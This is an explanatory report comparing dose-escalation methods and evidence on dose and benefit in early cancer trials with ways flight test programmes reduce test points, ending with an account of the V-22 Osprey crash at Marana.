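Riviere and colleagues found 491 papers proposing new designs for early cancer trials. More than 60 percent of the proposals were model-based and fewer than 10 percent were rule-based, almost the reverse of the proportions in published trials. Few of the new designs have shown an advantage in real trials, so cautious sponsors have little reason to switch. Only about half of recent papers on such methods offer software or code.

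Model-based designs also require more work, because the model has to be refitted before each decision. Li and colleagues report that many practitioners see the model as a "black box", and they list shortages of time, money, statistical help and published examples as further barriers. A safety committee can check a 3+3 decision by counting toxicities in at most six patients, but it may have to accept a model's recommendation without being able to check it. Regulators can also discourage companies from changing designs, as in the OVI-117 dispute, because proposing an unfamiliar design risks a delay that could be longer than the time the design would save.

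BOIN removes several of these obstacles, which is probably why it has spread faster than older model-based methods. Investigators can print its decision table before the trial starts, and the FDA formally recognised it as fit for dose-finding in 2021. The PMDA slides recommend model-based or model-assisted designs for single-drug trials that escalate on DLTs, and suggest model-assisted ones for teams that have no experience with models or want simpler decisions.

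Newer trials also combine the approaches. *A multi-centre, phase 1a/1b dose escalation and expansion study* describes a trial of T-Bren, an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug to tumours. The trial used accelerated titration only for the first dose level, which had one patient, and then treated two to four patients per level under rules similar to BOIN's. From 2.6 milligrams per kilogram upward, the planned doses rose by 0.6 milligrams per kilogram at a time, so the steps shrank from 23 percent to 9 percent. *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* describes a trial that had to watch for DLTs for nine weeks, so it used a time-to-event version of BOIN to avoid waiting that long before each increase.

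## Do patients on the lowest doses do worse?

People who complain that small steps undertreat patients assume that a low dose helps them less than a high one. This was reasonable for traditional chemotherapy. These drugs kill dividing cells, healthy or cancerous, so a dose that harms the bone marrow is probably killing tumour cells too. In laboratory tests, higher doses generally killed more cells, and oncologists expected the same in patients. If harm and benefit rise together, the highest dose patients can tolerate is also the most effective.

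Early reviews seemed to confirm this. *Response rates, duration of response, and dose response effects* (Von Hoff and Turner, 1991) covered 228 phase I trials from 1970 to 1983, with 7,960 patients. About 6 percent responded. A few responded to as little as 3 to 5 percent of the dose later recommended for phase II trials, but most responses came at 80 to 120 percent of it. Von Hoff and Turner concluded that patients had their best chance at the higher dose levels and called for faster escalation. *Therapeutic response and potential pitfalls in phase I clinical trials of anticancer agents* (Itoh, 1994) covered 56 Japanese trials, in which 62 percent of responses came at 76 to 125 percent of the recommended dose.

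These percentages are shares of all responses, not response rates. Trials often treat more people near the recommended dose, so more responses would occur there even if every dose worked equally well. *Dose-response relationship in phase I clinical trials* (García, Olmos and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence, from 1,182 patients followed at 14 European institutions. Among the 328 on chemotherapy, those on higher doses lived longer.

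Brock and colleagues are more sceptical. They fitted response curves to 93 series of doses and found little sign that response rose with dose, even for chemotherapy. Trials with so few patients per dose can easily miss a real rise, although similarly small trials did show toxicity rising.

### Two hospitals find no clear penalty

The assumption is more doubtful for targeted drugs, because they may work at doses that cause little harm. Postel-Vinay, Arkenau and colleagues (2009), in *Clinical benefit in Phase-I trials of novel molecularly targeted agents*, tested the assumption using data from 135 patients in 15 trials at the Royal Marsden Hospital in England. They grouped patients by their dose as a share of the MTD eventually found in their trial. Their main measure was the non-progression rate, the share of patients whose cancer had shrunk or stayed stable.

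| Dose as a share of the MTD | Patients | Non-progression at 3 months | Non-progression at 6 months | Responses | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 percent | 28 | 21 percent | 11 percent | 1 | 30 weeks |
| 34 to 66 percent | 22 | 50 percent | 27 percent | 3 | 48 weeks |
| Above 66 percent | 85 | 31 percent | 14 percent | 1 | 41 weeks |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Postel-Vinay and colleagues concluded that patients far below the MTD might still benefit, and suggested that this could make people more willing to join a trial at an early dose level.

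A larger study at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had similar results. *Phase I oncology studies* (Jain, Lee and colleagues, 2010) analysed 683 patients in 24 trials, almost all of whom received targeted drugs. After three months, 32.9 percent of patients on a quarter of the MTD or less were still on treatment, compared with 25.2 percent of those on 75 to 100 percent of it. The low-dose group also did at least as well on response, survival and side effects.

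The Royal Marsden data cover too few patients to show that low doses are as good as high ones. The lowest dose band had the lowest non-progression rates and the shortest survival. It had only 28 patients, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its three-month non-progression rate is wide, running from 27 percentage points below the top band's rate to 9 points above it. The statistical test was for a steady rise or fall across the bands, so it could easily have missed a peak in the middle. There were only five responses among 135 patients, which is too few to compare response rates between bands.

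Non-progression is a weak measure of benefit because some cancers grow slowly without treatment. In the chemotherapy trials that Von Hoff and Turner reviewed, patients with stable disease had received a median of 49 percent of the recommended dose, and those whose tumours partly shrank had received a median of 84 percent. A study that used stable disease as its measure of benefit might therefore have found no effect of dose even for chemotherapy.

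To check whether the drugs had any effect, Postel-Vinay and colleagues compared how fast tumours grew before and during treatment. Patients whose disease stayed under control for more than six months took about three times as long to progress as they had before the trial. Those who progressed between three and six months took only 1.1 times as long, which suggests little or no effect. Even the threefold increase is uncertain, because selecting the patients who went longest without progressing tends to produce a large increase.

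Neither hospital assigned doses at random. A patient's dose depended on which trial they joined and when. Pooling patients on different drugs can also hide a real effect of dose. Suppose drug A shrinks tumours in 10 percent of patients at low doses and 20 percent at high doses, while drug B does so in 2 percent and 4 percent. Drug A starts far below its MTD, so 40 patients get low doses and 20 get high ones. Drug B starts close to its MTD, so 10 patients get low doses and 50 get high ones. The pooled response rates are 8.4 percent at low doses and 8.6 percent at high doses, even though the higher dose doubled the response rate for each drug.

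### Larger studies disagree

Comparing patients within the same trial avoids this problem. *Meta-analysis of the Relationship Between Dose and Benefit* (2012) did this for 1,908 patients in 55 NCI-sponsored trials of targeted drugs, and found the opposite of what the two hospitals had found. Survival improved as the dose rose, with a hazard ratio for death of 0.37 (a ratio below 1 means a lower death rate at higher doses). The odds of a response also rose, by a factor of 1.56, but that result could be due to chance (*P* = 0.10).

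García and colleagues found that, among their 854 patients on targeted drugs, those who received 40 to 80 percent of the MTD lived longest. Those whose tumours shrank had received a median of 50 percent. This resembles the Royal Marsden pattern but isn't fully independent support for it, because the two studies share some investigators and cover overlapping years, so they may include some of the same patients. Only about 3 percent of all García's patients, including those on chemotherapy, responded, so the 50 percent figure is based on very few people.

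In more recent trials, response rates rose with dose, but by very different amounts for different kinds of drug. *Relationship Between Response and Dose in Published, Contemporary Phase I Oncology Trials* (Hazim, Mills and colleagues, 2020) collected results for 2,506 patients from 93 single-drug trials published between 2015 and 2018. The table shows the share of patients who responded, by dose relative to the one recommended for phase II.

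| Share of the recommended dose | All drugs | Small-molecule targeted drugs | Targeted antibodies | Immunotherapies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 percent | 12 percent | 21 percent | 5 percent | 19 percent |
| 41 to 80 percent | 17 percent | 23 percent | 13 percent | 19 percent |
| 81 to 120 percent | 23 percent | 24 percent | 23 percent | 23 percent |
| Above 120 percent | 29 percent | 34 percent | 15 percent | 40 percent |

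Patients on the lowest doses of small-molecule drugs did almost as well as those near the recommended dose, but patients on the lowest doses of targeted antibodies did much worse. The last immunotherapy figure represents two patients out of five.

Pooling probably exaggerates the rise here. Hazim and colleagues note that investigators tend to enlarge a trial when the drug produces responses. If they give the extra patients doses at or near the recommended one, a larger share of the patients in that dose band will be taking the more successful drugs.

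The studies suggest that patients on about half the MTD of a targeted drug lose little or no benefit, while those on the very lowest doses probably do somewhat worse, especially with antibodies. But the studies can't show where the loss begins, because their dose bands are too wide. The "up to 33 percent" band, for example, includes patients on anything from a thousandth of the MTD to a third of it.

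### Why a higher dose can add nothing

A targeted drug can run out of target. If a drug binds to its target and comes off again, the share of the target it occupies at a concentration *C* is roughly

*C* / (*K* + *C*),

where *K* is the concentration that occupies half of it. Occupancy rises almost in proportion to the dose at first, then flattens as free target becomes scarce. Suppose that concentration is proportional to dose, and that a drug occupies 90 percent of its target at a quarter of the MTD. *K* is then the concentration reached at about 2.8 percent of the MTD, and the other figures follow.

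| Dose as a share of the MTD | Share of the target occupied |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 3 percent |
| 1 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | 78 percent |
| 25 percent | 90 percent |
| 100 percent | 97 percent |

Raising the dose from 1 to 10 percent of the MTD triples the occupancy. Raising it from 25 to 100 percent adds only seven percentage points but may add a lot of toxicity if the drug also acts on other molecules.

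Ibrutinib, a leukaemia drug, shows how far above saturation a dose can be. It blocks an enzyme called BTK by bonding to it permanently, so the formula does not strictly apply, but the drug's effect levels off in the same way. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* (Skånland and Tjønnfjord, 2022) describes the first trial, which tested five daily doses from 1.25 to 12.5 milligrams per kilogram. From 2.5 milligrams upward, the drug occupied more than 95 percent of BTK and response rates were similar. The protocol still allowed the dose to rise three levels above the first one that fully occupied the enzyme, which is how the trial reached its highest dose. Only two of the 56 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, so side effects gave the investigators little reason to stop.

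A later trial found the same response rate at 420 and 840 milligrams a day, and 420 became the approved dose. For a 70-kilogram patient, though, 2.5 milligrams per kilogram is only 175 milligrams. In a small follow-up study, doctors lowered patients' daily dose from 420 to 280 and then to 140 milligrams over three 28-day cycles. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* (Zettler, 2024) reports that BTK occupancy stayed above 95 percent.

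That study does not show that 140 milligrams would work from the start, because it measured the drug's effect on its target, not how long patients lived, and everyone in it had already spent a cycle on 420 milligrams. Skånland and Tjønnfjord do cite several retrospective studies in which patients whose doctors reduced the dose did no worse. Missing doses may matter more than reducing them. In one trial, the disease progressed sooner in patients who went at least eight days in a row without ibrutinib. A dose that makes people interrupt treatment can therefore be less effective than a lower one they can keep taking.

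Randomised comparisons avoid the problem that patients on different doses may also differ in other ways. *Redefining the primary objective of phase I oncology trials* (Ratain, 2014) cites a randomised phase II trial of temsirolimus, a kidney cancer drug, which concluded that weekly doses of 25, 75 and 250 milligrams were equivalent. The developers took 25 milligrams into phase III. Brock and colleagues report very similar survival and response in a phase III trial that randomly assigned almost 700 patients to 2 or 10 milligrams per kilogram of the immunotherapy pembrolizumab. Patients at the lower doses of these drugs would have gained little or nothing from a faster escalation, even if they counted as undertreated on the 1997 measure.

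Other targeted drugs need higher doses. In a phase I trial of idelalisib, another leukaemia drug, patients who took at least 150 milligrams twice a day went a median of 32 months before their disease progressed, compared with 7 months on lower doses. With venetoclax, 58 percent of patients on less than 400 milligrams were free of progression after 15 months, compared with 77 percent of those on more than 400. Neither comparison was randomised, but the idelalisib gap is large.

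When patients take a drug can matter as well as the total dose. Zanubrutinib, which also blocks BTK, kept the enzyme occupied more consistently at 160 milligrams twice a day than at 320 milligrams once a day. Investigators who only raise a once-daily dose until side effects become too severe would not discover this.

### Project Optimus

Regulators have recognised for decades that the highest tolerated dose is not always the best one. An international guideline said so in 1994 and recommended randomised trials to compare doses. But in the Precision Oncology News article *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*, Ratain said that the FDA "basically gave oncology a pass". Ratain said regulators wanted drugs quickly and mistakenly believed that more drug was better. Zettler reports that of 116 cancer drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and August 2021, nearly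 40 percent had the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) as their recommended dose.

Patients and doctors often had to correct the dose later. Niraparib, an ovarian cancer drug, went on sale in 2017 at its MTD of 300 milligrams a day, which investigators had found with accelerated titration followed by the 3+3 design. In the main trial, side effects forced 69 percent of patients to drop to 200 milligrams, and about half of those then dropped to 100. The developer's later analysis found that patients on reduced doses went about as long without progression as those on the full dose. In 2020 the label changed to recommend 200 milligrams for lighter patients and those with low platelet counts. Faster escalation had reached the MTD with fewer patients on low doses, but the MTD was too high for many people.

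The FDA launched Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose cancer doses. It issued draft guidance in January 2023 and the final version, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*, in August 2024. The agency wants companies to identify a well-supported dose before they apply for approval, and its draft emphasised randomised comparisons of several doses. Pink Sheet's *No Excuses* reports that the FDA does not accept a place in one of its fast-track programmes as a reason to skip this work.

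Practice has changed only partly. Guigal-Stephan, Lockhart and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective review on the systematic implementation of ctDNA*, write that phase I cancer trials still largely follow methods designed for chemotherapy. BOIN designs have spread since Project Optimus began, but in their standard form they also look for the MTD and do not test whether half that dose would work as well.

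Investigators can take an easier step towards a comparison by "backfilling", which means adding patients at doses that have already passed the safety check while escalation continues at higher doses. This gives them more data on side effects and activity at the lower doses without delaying the next cohort. It also deliberately puts more people on doses below the MTD, which makes sense only if those doses have a fair chance of working.

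### What the comparison costs

Comparing doses properly takes many more patients than finding the MTD. Suppose the higher dose of a drug shrinks tumours in 40 percent of patients and the lower dose in 30 percent. With 30 patients on each dose, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 24 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss the difference. It would need about 350 patients per dose to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Small randomised comparisons can show that a lower dose is easier to tolerate, but they cannot rule out a moderate loss of benefit.

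Most of this effort would go to drugs that fail. Guigal-Stephan and colleagues write that more than 90 percent of phase I drugs never reach the market. If every developer added 60 patients to compare two doses and one drug in ten succeeded, they would add 600 patients for each approved drug. Waiting for early signs that a drug works before comparing doses would reduce this number considerably. Brock and colleagues accept that better dose-finding means larger early trials, but argue that it could largely move patients from later trials to earlier ones. They also argue that a single combined trial would avoid the break between phases.

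Developers who skip the comparison before approval often have to do it later. Of 132 cancer drug approvals between 2012 and 2022, 78 came with a requirement to collect more information about dosing afterwards, according to Zettler. FDA (2024) favors settling the dose before approval because a delay may expose large numbers of patients to a dose that they tolerate poorly or that does not give the most benefit.

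Companies also have less reason to look for a lower dose once a drug is on sale. Ratain describes ceritinib, a lung cancer drug approved at 750 milligrams a day on an empty stomach. The FDA suspected that 450 to 600 milligrams with food might work as well and cause fewer stomach problems, and required a trial to find out. If the FDA was right, the manufacturer, Novartis, would have to raise the price per milligram or lose 25 to 40 percent of its sales.

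### Very low starts are a separate problem

None of this justifies starting at a thousandth of a useful dose. In the example above, 25 percent of the MTD blocks almost as much of the target as the full dose does, but 0.1 percent blocks almost none of it. Some immune drugs can work while occupying very little of their target, as ERY974 did in laboratory tests, but many targeted drugs have to block most of it. Brock and colleagues found little relation between dose and response, but they still accept that any active drug must have a dose too low to have a noticeable effect. They credit laboratory research with keeping most trials above that level.

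*Dose-Levels and First Signs of Efficacy* suggests that targeted drugs start below the active dose range more often than chemotherapy does. Among trials that reported where the first sign of activity appeared, it came at the first dose level in 52 percent of chemotherapy trials but only 25 percent of targeted-drug trials. The review attributes this to targeted drugs starting too low and climbing by unsuitable rules, and it recommends accelerated titration. It counts stable disease as activity, so some of these signs may have had nothing to do with the drug, but that weakness affects both groups.

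Project Optimus largely doesn't address this problem. The draft guidance was not meant for choosing the starting dose in first-in-human trials, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA proposes guidance for dose optimization in oncology trials*. A company can follow the FDA's advice on comparing doses near the top of the range and still spend a year treating patients at the lowest doses.

If a drug's target saturates, it makes sense to raise the dose quickly while it barely affects the target, then slow down and compare doses once most of the target is blocked. The ibrutinib investigators could do this because they could measure BTK occupancy. It is harder with solid tumours, where Guigal-Stephan and colleagues consider repeated biopsies during treatment impractical. They propose tracking fragments of tumour DNA in the blood instead, and cite a study of immunotherapy patients in which a fall in tumour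 DNA within the first four weeks was associated with better outcomes. If such tests prove reliable, investigators could use early signs of benefit, as well as side effects, to decide when to stop doubling the dose.

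## How do flight test programmes save test points?

Each extra test point in a flight programme adds flying time and the salaries of everyone who prepares the flight and studies the results, much as each extra dose level in a cancer trial requires more patients and weeks. Test teams have several ways to fly fewer points or learn more from each one. Most of these methods depend on the aircraft's behaviour changing smoothly between the points the crew flies.

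### What a test point costs

The development programme for the F-35 fighter took more than 11 years, 9,200 flights, 17,000 flight hours and 65,000 test points, according to the US Navy's *F-35 Completes Comprehensive Flight Test Program* (2018). That is about seven points per flight and almost four per flight hour.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (GAO, 2017) that testing would finish 12 months late, adding more than $1.7 billion to development costs, or about $140 million a month. At the time, crews were completing an average of 220 test points a month on the aircraft's combat software and sensors. That works out at about $640,000 per point, but cancelling a point would have saved far less. The monthly figure covers the whole development contract, and the GAO also assumed that a later stage of testing would run until 2020.

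This delay came from software that arrived late and often failed, not from cautious steps. The watchdog group POGO, in *GAO: Now's Not the Time to Significantly Increase Funding for F-35*, adds that the test aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base were available only 48 percent of the time in the first nine months of 2016, while an efficient programme needs 80 percent. Discoveries in flight also created more testing. Based on past testing, GAO expected them to add 63 percent to the planned test points, while the programme dropped only 11 percent as unnecessary. A plan for 1,000 points would therefore grow to about 1,500.

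Flying can be a small part of a test programme's cost. *Opportunities for Lean Thinking in Aircraft Flight Testing and Evaluation* (Carreras, 2002) reports estimates from commercial programmes of $10,000 per flight hour and $30,000 per day. At the F-35's pace, a lost day would cost as much as the flying for about a dozen points. Much of the money pays for what Carreras calls a "standing army" of engineers, who analyse the data and change the design. Removing two points from a flight therefore saves little unless it eventually removes whole days from the schedule.

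Each test flight takes time to prepare and review. On a typical day, technicians inspect the aircraft and its instruments, and the whole team goes through the plan. During the flight, engineers in a control room watch the most important measurements by radio link. Afterwards, the team reviews the flight, processes the data and writes instructions for the next one. For hazardous tests such as flutter and spins, the Society of Experimental Test Pilots' *Experimental and Engineering Test Operations* also requires a second "chase" aircraft, whose pilot watches the first.

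Before moving to the next test point, the team checks whether the aircraft behaved as predicted. Jurado and McGehee (2022), in *Outcome-Based Framework for Online Model Validation and Risk Awareness*, use the example of a sideslip, in which the nose points to one side of the direction of travel. If the measured angle differs from the simulator's by more than 2 degrees, the team may have to review the data on the ground before continuing. Faster analysis can shorten this wait without widening the gap between points. The method in *A Data-driven Approach for Rapid Detection of Aeroelastic Modes* (2024) took about 45 seconds on a laptop to extract an aircraft's main vibrations from the data for one flutter test point.

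Repeating test points can add more flying than spacing them closely. *A Data-Based Architecture for Flight Test without Test Points* (Harp, Ott and colleagues, 2025) describes a large US Air Force programme that planned 2,199 points to test an aircraft's structure. Crews flew 13,500 manoeuvres to complete them, about six per point, because engineers reject data when the pilot misses the planned speed, altitude or load by too much. Halving the number of planned points would have halved the flying, but getting every manoeuvre right the first time would have cut it by 84 percent.

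Harp and colleagues conclude that the programme could have widened its flight envelope in one year instead of six. That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that only structural manoeuvres held the programme back. The F-35's troubles show that software and repairs can also take a lot of time.

### Combining tests and sweeping through conditions

Several groups of engineers can save flights by sharing them. Until the 1970s, the US Air Force and its manufacturers largely took turns testing a new aircraft, and often repeated each other's work. In 1972 the Air Force began combining them into one team. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flight-Test Transformation* (2012) gives the example of Pave Tack, a night attack system for the F-111. Its crews tested the equipment on flights that closely resembled combat missions, so the same flights served the engineers and the future users. The first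 test programme took about eight months and needed only two crews.

RAND, a research organisation, reached a similar view in *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (2004), where interviewees generally agreed that combined teams avoid redundant tests. This is the safest way to save test points because the crew still flies every condition, so nobody has to guess the results for untested ones. Tests can be combined only when they can share an aircraft with the same weight, equipment and instruments. Combining them can also make the build-up harder to plan, because a point that is low-risk for one group may be risky for another.

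Crews can also collect useful data between test points. *Data-Driven Aerospace Engineering* (2020) explains that teams traditionally started recording only when someone called "data on" at a test point, because storage was limited. Storage is no longer the problem, but engineers still analyse most data one condition at a time and don't use the data from much of the flight.

A pilot can cover ten speeds in one continuous manoeuvre by accelerating slowly through them instead of stopping at each. Yechout and Braman (1984) developed a way to predict an aircraft's performance in unaccelerated flight from a small number of these slowly changing manoeuvres. *Real-Time Onboard Global Nonlinear Aerodynamic Modeling from Flight Data* (Brandon and Morelli, 2014) describes tests in which the pilot of an Impala jet flew specially designed manoeuvres while an onboard computer built a model of how the aircraft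 responded across a wide range of conditions.

A sweep covers every speed in its range, but engineers have to assume that the aircraft behaves the same when passing through a speed as it would when holding it. That assumption is reasonable for drag if the pilot accelerates slowly, but poor for flutter, because engineers have to measure damping at a steady speed.

### Choosing points statistically

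Suppose engineers want to know how drag depends on speed, altitude and weight. Testing five values of each in every combination would take 125 points. A statistical method called design of experiments can take far fewer. One common version, the central composite design, uses the corners of the range, its centre, and two points along each axis. For *k* variables, that makes

2ᵏ + 2*k* + 1

points, or 15 for three variables. With four variables, it needs 25 points where the full grid needs 625.

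The engineers then fit a curved surface to the results. For two variables *x*₁ and *x*₂, its formula is

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁₁*x*₁² + *b*₂₂*x*₂² + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂.

Along any straight line, such a surface can bend in only one direction. It can represent drag that rises faster and faster with speed, but not damping that holds steady, drops sharply over a 10-knot range and then recovers. If the drop falls between the test points, the surface will miss it and the fit will still look good.

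Tucker and colleagues (2008), in *Application of Design of Experiments to Flight Test*, used a real flight test programme to compare five ways of choosing points:

- the traditional survey, with points chosen by experts
- the experts' points, with others added to make a fairly fine, balanced grid
- a central composite design with points along the axes
- a central composite design whose axis points lie on the faces of the range, with extra points inside
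- a design that places one such face-centred pattern inside another

Tucker and colleagues compared the flight hours each design used with how much it revealed about the aircraft, measured by statistical confidence and power (the chance of detecting a real effect). The statistical designs generally gave a similar understanding with 50 to 80 percent less flying. The researchers also added a single test point to the third design to show that a team can follow up an unexpected result without starting again.

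These are large savings, but they come from one programme, and the measure of knowledge favours the statistical designs. Confidence and power show how well the data determine a surface if it has the right shape, but not how likely the team is to miss a sudden change that the formula leaves out. The team could use some of the saved hours to check the fitted surface. *Design of Experiments Development for Rotorcraft Acoustic Flight Testing* (2025) describes a campaign in which the US Army and NASA measured helicopter noise with three statistical designs. They also planned flights at conditions in between, to see whether the fitted surfaces predicted the noise there correctly.

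Statistical designs are also hard to combine with build-up. Statisticians usually prefer to run test points in random order, so that changes in weather or fuel load are not mistaken for effects of speed. But a random order might require the crew to fly at the highest speed and weight on the first flight. The method is therefore much better suited to the part of the flight envelope that the team has already cleared than to the edge.

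### Predicting a limit without reaching it

Some limits are too dangerous to test directly. Carreras notes that crews never deliberately fly at the predicted flutter speed. Engineers have to extrapolate from lower speeds and can choose only how far to extrapolate.

Wing twist is a simple example. Air pressure twists a wing slightly, the twist increases the force on the wing, and that twists it more. At a high enough pressure, called the divergence pressure, the twist grows until the wing breaks. If *q* is the pressure of the oncoming air and *q*_D is the divergence pressure, the twist θ in a simple model is

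θ = θ₀*q* / (*q*_D − *q*),

where θ₀ is a constant. Rearranging gives

θ / *q* = θ / *q*_D + θ₀ / *q*_D.

A graph of θ/*q* against θ is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1/*q*_D. Two safe measurements are enough to draw the line and calculate the limit.

Suppose the true limit is 500 units of pressure and θ₀ is 2 degrees. The wing twists by 0.50 degrees at a pressure of 100, by 1.33 at 200 and by 3.00 at 300. The limit calculated from the first two measurements is exactly 500. But if the reading at 200 is 5 percent too low, the calculated limit rises to 575, which is 15 percent too high. With the points at 200 and 300, a reading 5 percent too low at 300 gives 535, which is 7 percent too high. Stopping at 200 saves a test point but roughly doubles the error in the estimated limit.

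This calculation also assumes that the same process continues up to the limit, so it does not predict flutter that begins before that point or changes in the airflow near the speed of sound.

Computer simulation can also replace some flying, if engineers check it against the aircraft at selected points. RAND found that almost every programme used simulation, which always made live tests less risky and often made them shorter. But in many programmes, some of the models were not good enough to justify skipping a live test. Testing still took about 21 percent of an aircraft's development cost on average, and RAND saw no clear trend in that cost over 20 to 30 years. Aircraft had become more complex, which probably offset the savings.

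Jurado and McGehee propose a better check on the simulator than the 2-degree rule. Before a new aircraft flies, its designers already simulate thousands of slightly altered versions of it to find out which ones would lose control. Jurado and McGehee suggest using the flight data to work out which version the real aircraft most resembles. If that version is clearly among the safe ones, the team continues.

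They tried this on three simulated flights, all of which would have failed the 2-degree rule. In the first, the aircraft was clearly one of the safe versions, so the crew could have continued without a delay. In the second, it might have been one of the unsafe ones. In the third, it did not resemble any version the designers had simulated, so the team had no valid prediction for the next point. The proposed rule gives a much clearer warning on the third flight than the 2-degree rule does, but a real programme would still have to show that it works as well in flight.

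### Flight testing without test points

Harp and colleagues want to eliminate predefined test points. The pilot would fly without having to hit exact conditions, and a statistical model would learn from all the data. The model starts from a rough physical description of an aircraft and corrects it wherever it doesn't match the measurements. It uses Gaussian process regression, which gives an estimate for every flight condition and a measure of its uncertainty.

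The team tested the idea on the T-38C, a supersonic jet trainer, to estimate its short-period motion, the quick pitching that follows a movement of the elevator. Pilots normally measure this with sharp control inputs at precise flight conditions. The team deliberately began with a model of a different aircraft, the A-7E. *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Bostock, Pruitt-Kennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that after one flight of slow, rollercoaster-like manoeuvres, the corrected model agreed with sixty years of T-38 measurements about as well as those measurements agree with each other. A companion paper, *Physics-informed Gaussian Processes* (2025), used the same approach to estimate the forces that pitch the nose up or down.

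This is an impressive saving, but the T-38 is an old and very well-understood aircraft, and it was flying inside a long-established envelope. The test shows that the method can recover known behaviour with fewer test points, but does not show that a crew could rely on the method to enter unknown conditions.

The model does make its assumption about smoothness explicit, in a number called the length scale. This sets how far the flight condition can change before one measurement stops being a good guide. In the version that Bostock and colleagues used, the correlation between two conditions *r* length scales apart is

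ρ = (1 + √5*r* + 5*r*²/3) × e^(−√5*r*).

After one accurate measurement, the share of the original uncertainty that remains at distance *r* is √(1 − ρ²):

| Distance from the measurement, in length scales | Uncertainty remaining |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31 percent |
| 0.5 | 56 percent |
| 1 | 85 percent |
| 2 | 99 percent |

Suppose the model, fitted to data from slower flight, has a length scale of Mach 0.2, and the crew takes a measurement at Mach 0.80. The model will estimate that 31 percent of the uncertainty remains at Mach 0.85. But an aircraft's behaviour can change quickly near the speed of sound. If the true length scale there is Mach 0.05, 85 percent remains. The model would then be most overconfident near the speed of sound, where the crew most needs a warning.

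Bostock and colleagues used the same kind of model to choose the next manoeuvre during a flight. One pilot flew a simulated F-16C eight times with each of three methods. The first was a fixed list. The second always picked the manoeuvre that would give the model the most information, and the third looked two manoeuvres ahead and was designed to save fuel. Every flight had ten manoeuvres, and the first three were the same every time.

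| Method | Fuel used (pounds) | Uncertainty removed | Uncertainty removed per 1,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 1,667 | 0.358 | 0.215 |
| Best next manoeuvre | 929 | 0.317 | 0.341 |
| Two manoeuvres ahead | 753 | 0.342 | 0.454 |

The two-ahead method used less than half as much fuel as the fixed list and yielded nearly as much information. A crew could use the fuel saved to fly more manoeuvres. But the fixed list raised the load on the aircraft gradually, while the other two methods had no penalty for danger and could select a hard pull-up straight after the opening manoeuvres. Like the statistical designs, they are ready for exploring a cleared envelope, but a team would need to add a build-up rule before using them to widen one.

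### When the smallest input is not the safest

Build-up usually goes from slow to fast and from small control movements to large ones. Jespersen (2021), a US Navy test pilot and instructor, argues in *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach* that this order is sometimes wrong. Jespersen wants teams to also consider how hard a test point is to fly and what the aircraft is doing when the point ends.

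The T-6B, a propeller-driven trainer, rolls slowly at low and medium speeds. If the pilot starts a full roll with a small stick movement, the aircraft spends a long time upside down, its nose drops, and it finishes the roll in a steep dive. A larger movement completes the roll faster and leaves the aircraft in a more predictable position, so Jespersen considers it the safer first step.

The T-38C has a similar problem with speed. At high altitude and low speed, its engines can flame out if the pilot moves the throttle too quickly, and even a normal movement after the end of a test point may be enough. Starting at a higher speed gives the pilot more freedom to move the throttle. The aircraft also responds sluggishly in pitch when it is slow and very sharply when it is fast, so a pilot who gets used to large stick movements at low speed may overstress the aircraft at high speed. Working down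 from a higher speed can therefore carry less risk.

Jespersen discusses the order of test points, not their number, and draws on experience instead of accident statistics. But if the gentlest-looking point is more dangerous than the next one, flying it first adds cost and risk. The examples also show that build-up relies on the assumption that danger rises steadily with speed or the size of an input. Jespersen recommends that teams reconsider the order as they learn how the aircraft behaves.

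### Releasing the envelope in parts

A programme can also keep all its test points but let aircraft enter service before testing is finished. The C-17 transport aircraft entered service while crews at Edwards were still testing it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force units began with a limited flight envelope, which the Air Force expanded each time the testers cleared more. This approach suits a transport aircraft because it does much of its useful work well inside its limits.

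In *Aerospace Testing International*, two engineers, Ridgway and Robinson, debated how fast flight testing should be. Robinson argued that fast testing gets a new aircraft to its users sooner, even if with reduced abilities, and lets the team concentrate on the most needed parts of the envelope. Ridgway replied that a team without time to analyse its data will choose its next tests badly, and may repeat some points and leave out others. Incremental release provides most of the benefit Robinson described without necessarily causing the problem Ridgway raised, because testers can take their time at the edge of the envelope while others fly in the middle.

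Clearing part of the flight envelope for service before testing ends assumes that later findings at the edge will not affect the part already in use. When that is wrong, the repairs are expensive. The Pentagon had bought 285 F-35s by early 2017, well before testing ended. Fixing aircraft it had already bought had cost $1.77 billion, or about $6 million each, and later tests were still finding problems, including one in the outer wing of the Navy's version. Once an aircraft is in service, the remaining tests can also look optional. Bill Flanagan, a retired Air Force tester, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when a programme runs late and over budget, managers try to cut the testing because it is the part still unfinished.

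## What happened when test points were cut to save time or money?

Managers have cut or rushed flight tests to save time or money, with results ranging from fatal crashes to delays that the cuts failed to prevent. The V-22 Osprey programme dropped test points near the dangerous conditions that later led to a crash that killed 19 Marines. The Gulfstream G650 team flew many test points but did not stop to work out what two warnings meant. The F-35 programme deleted test points several times and still finished late.

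### The V-22 crash at Marana

The V-22 is a tiltrotor, an aircraft with a large rotor at each wingtip. It takes off and lands like a helicopter and tilts the rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. On the night of 8 April 2000, military crews were evaluating it under realistic conditions at Marana, Arizona, when the second of two V-22s approaching the airport rolled over and crashed, killing 19 Marines.

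The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the US defence secretary appointed that December, describes how the approach went wrong. The lead pilot began descending late and with a tailwind, so the aircraft came down faster than normal. The second crew began slowing down 11 seconds after the first, climbed briefly, and then descended at more than 3,900 feet per minute, presumably to stay in formation. They lost control about 300 feet above the ground.

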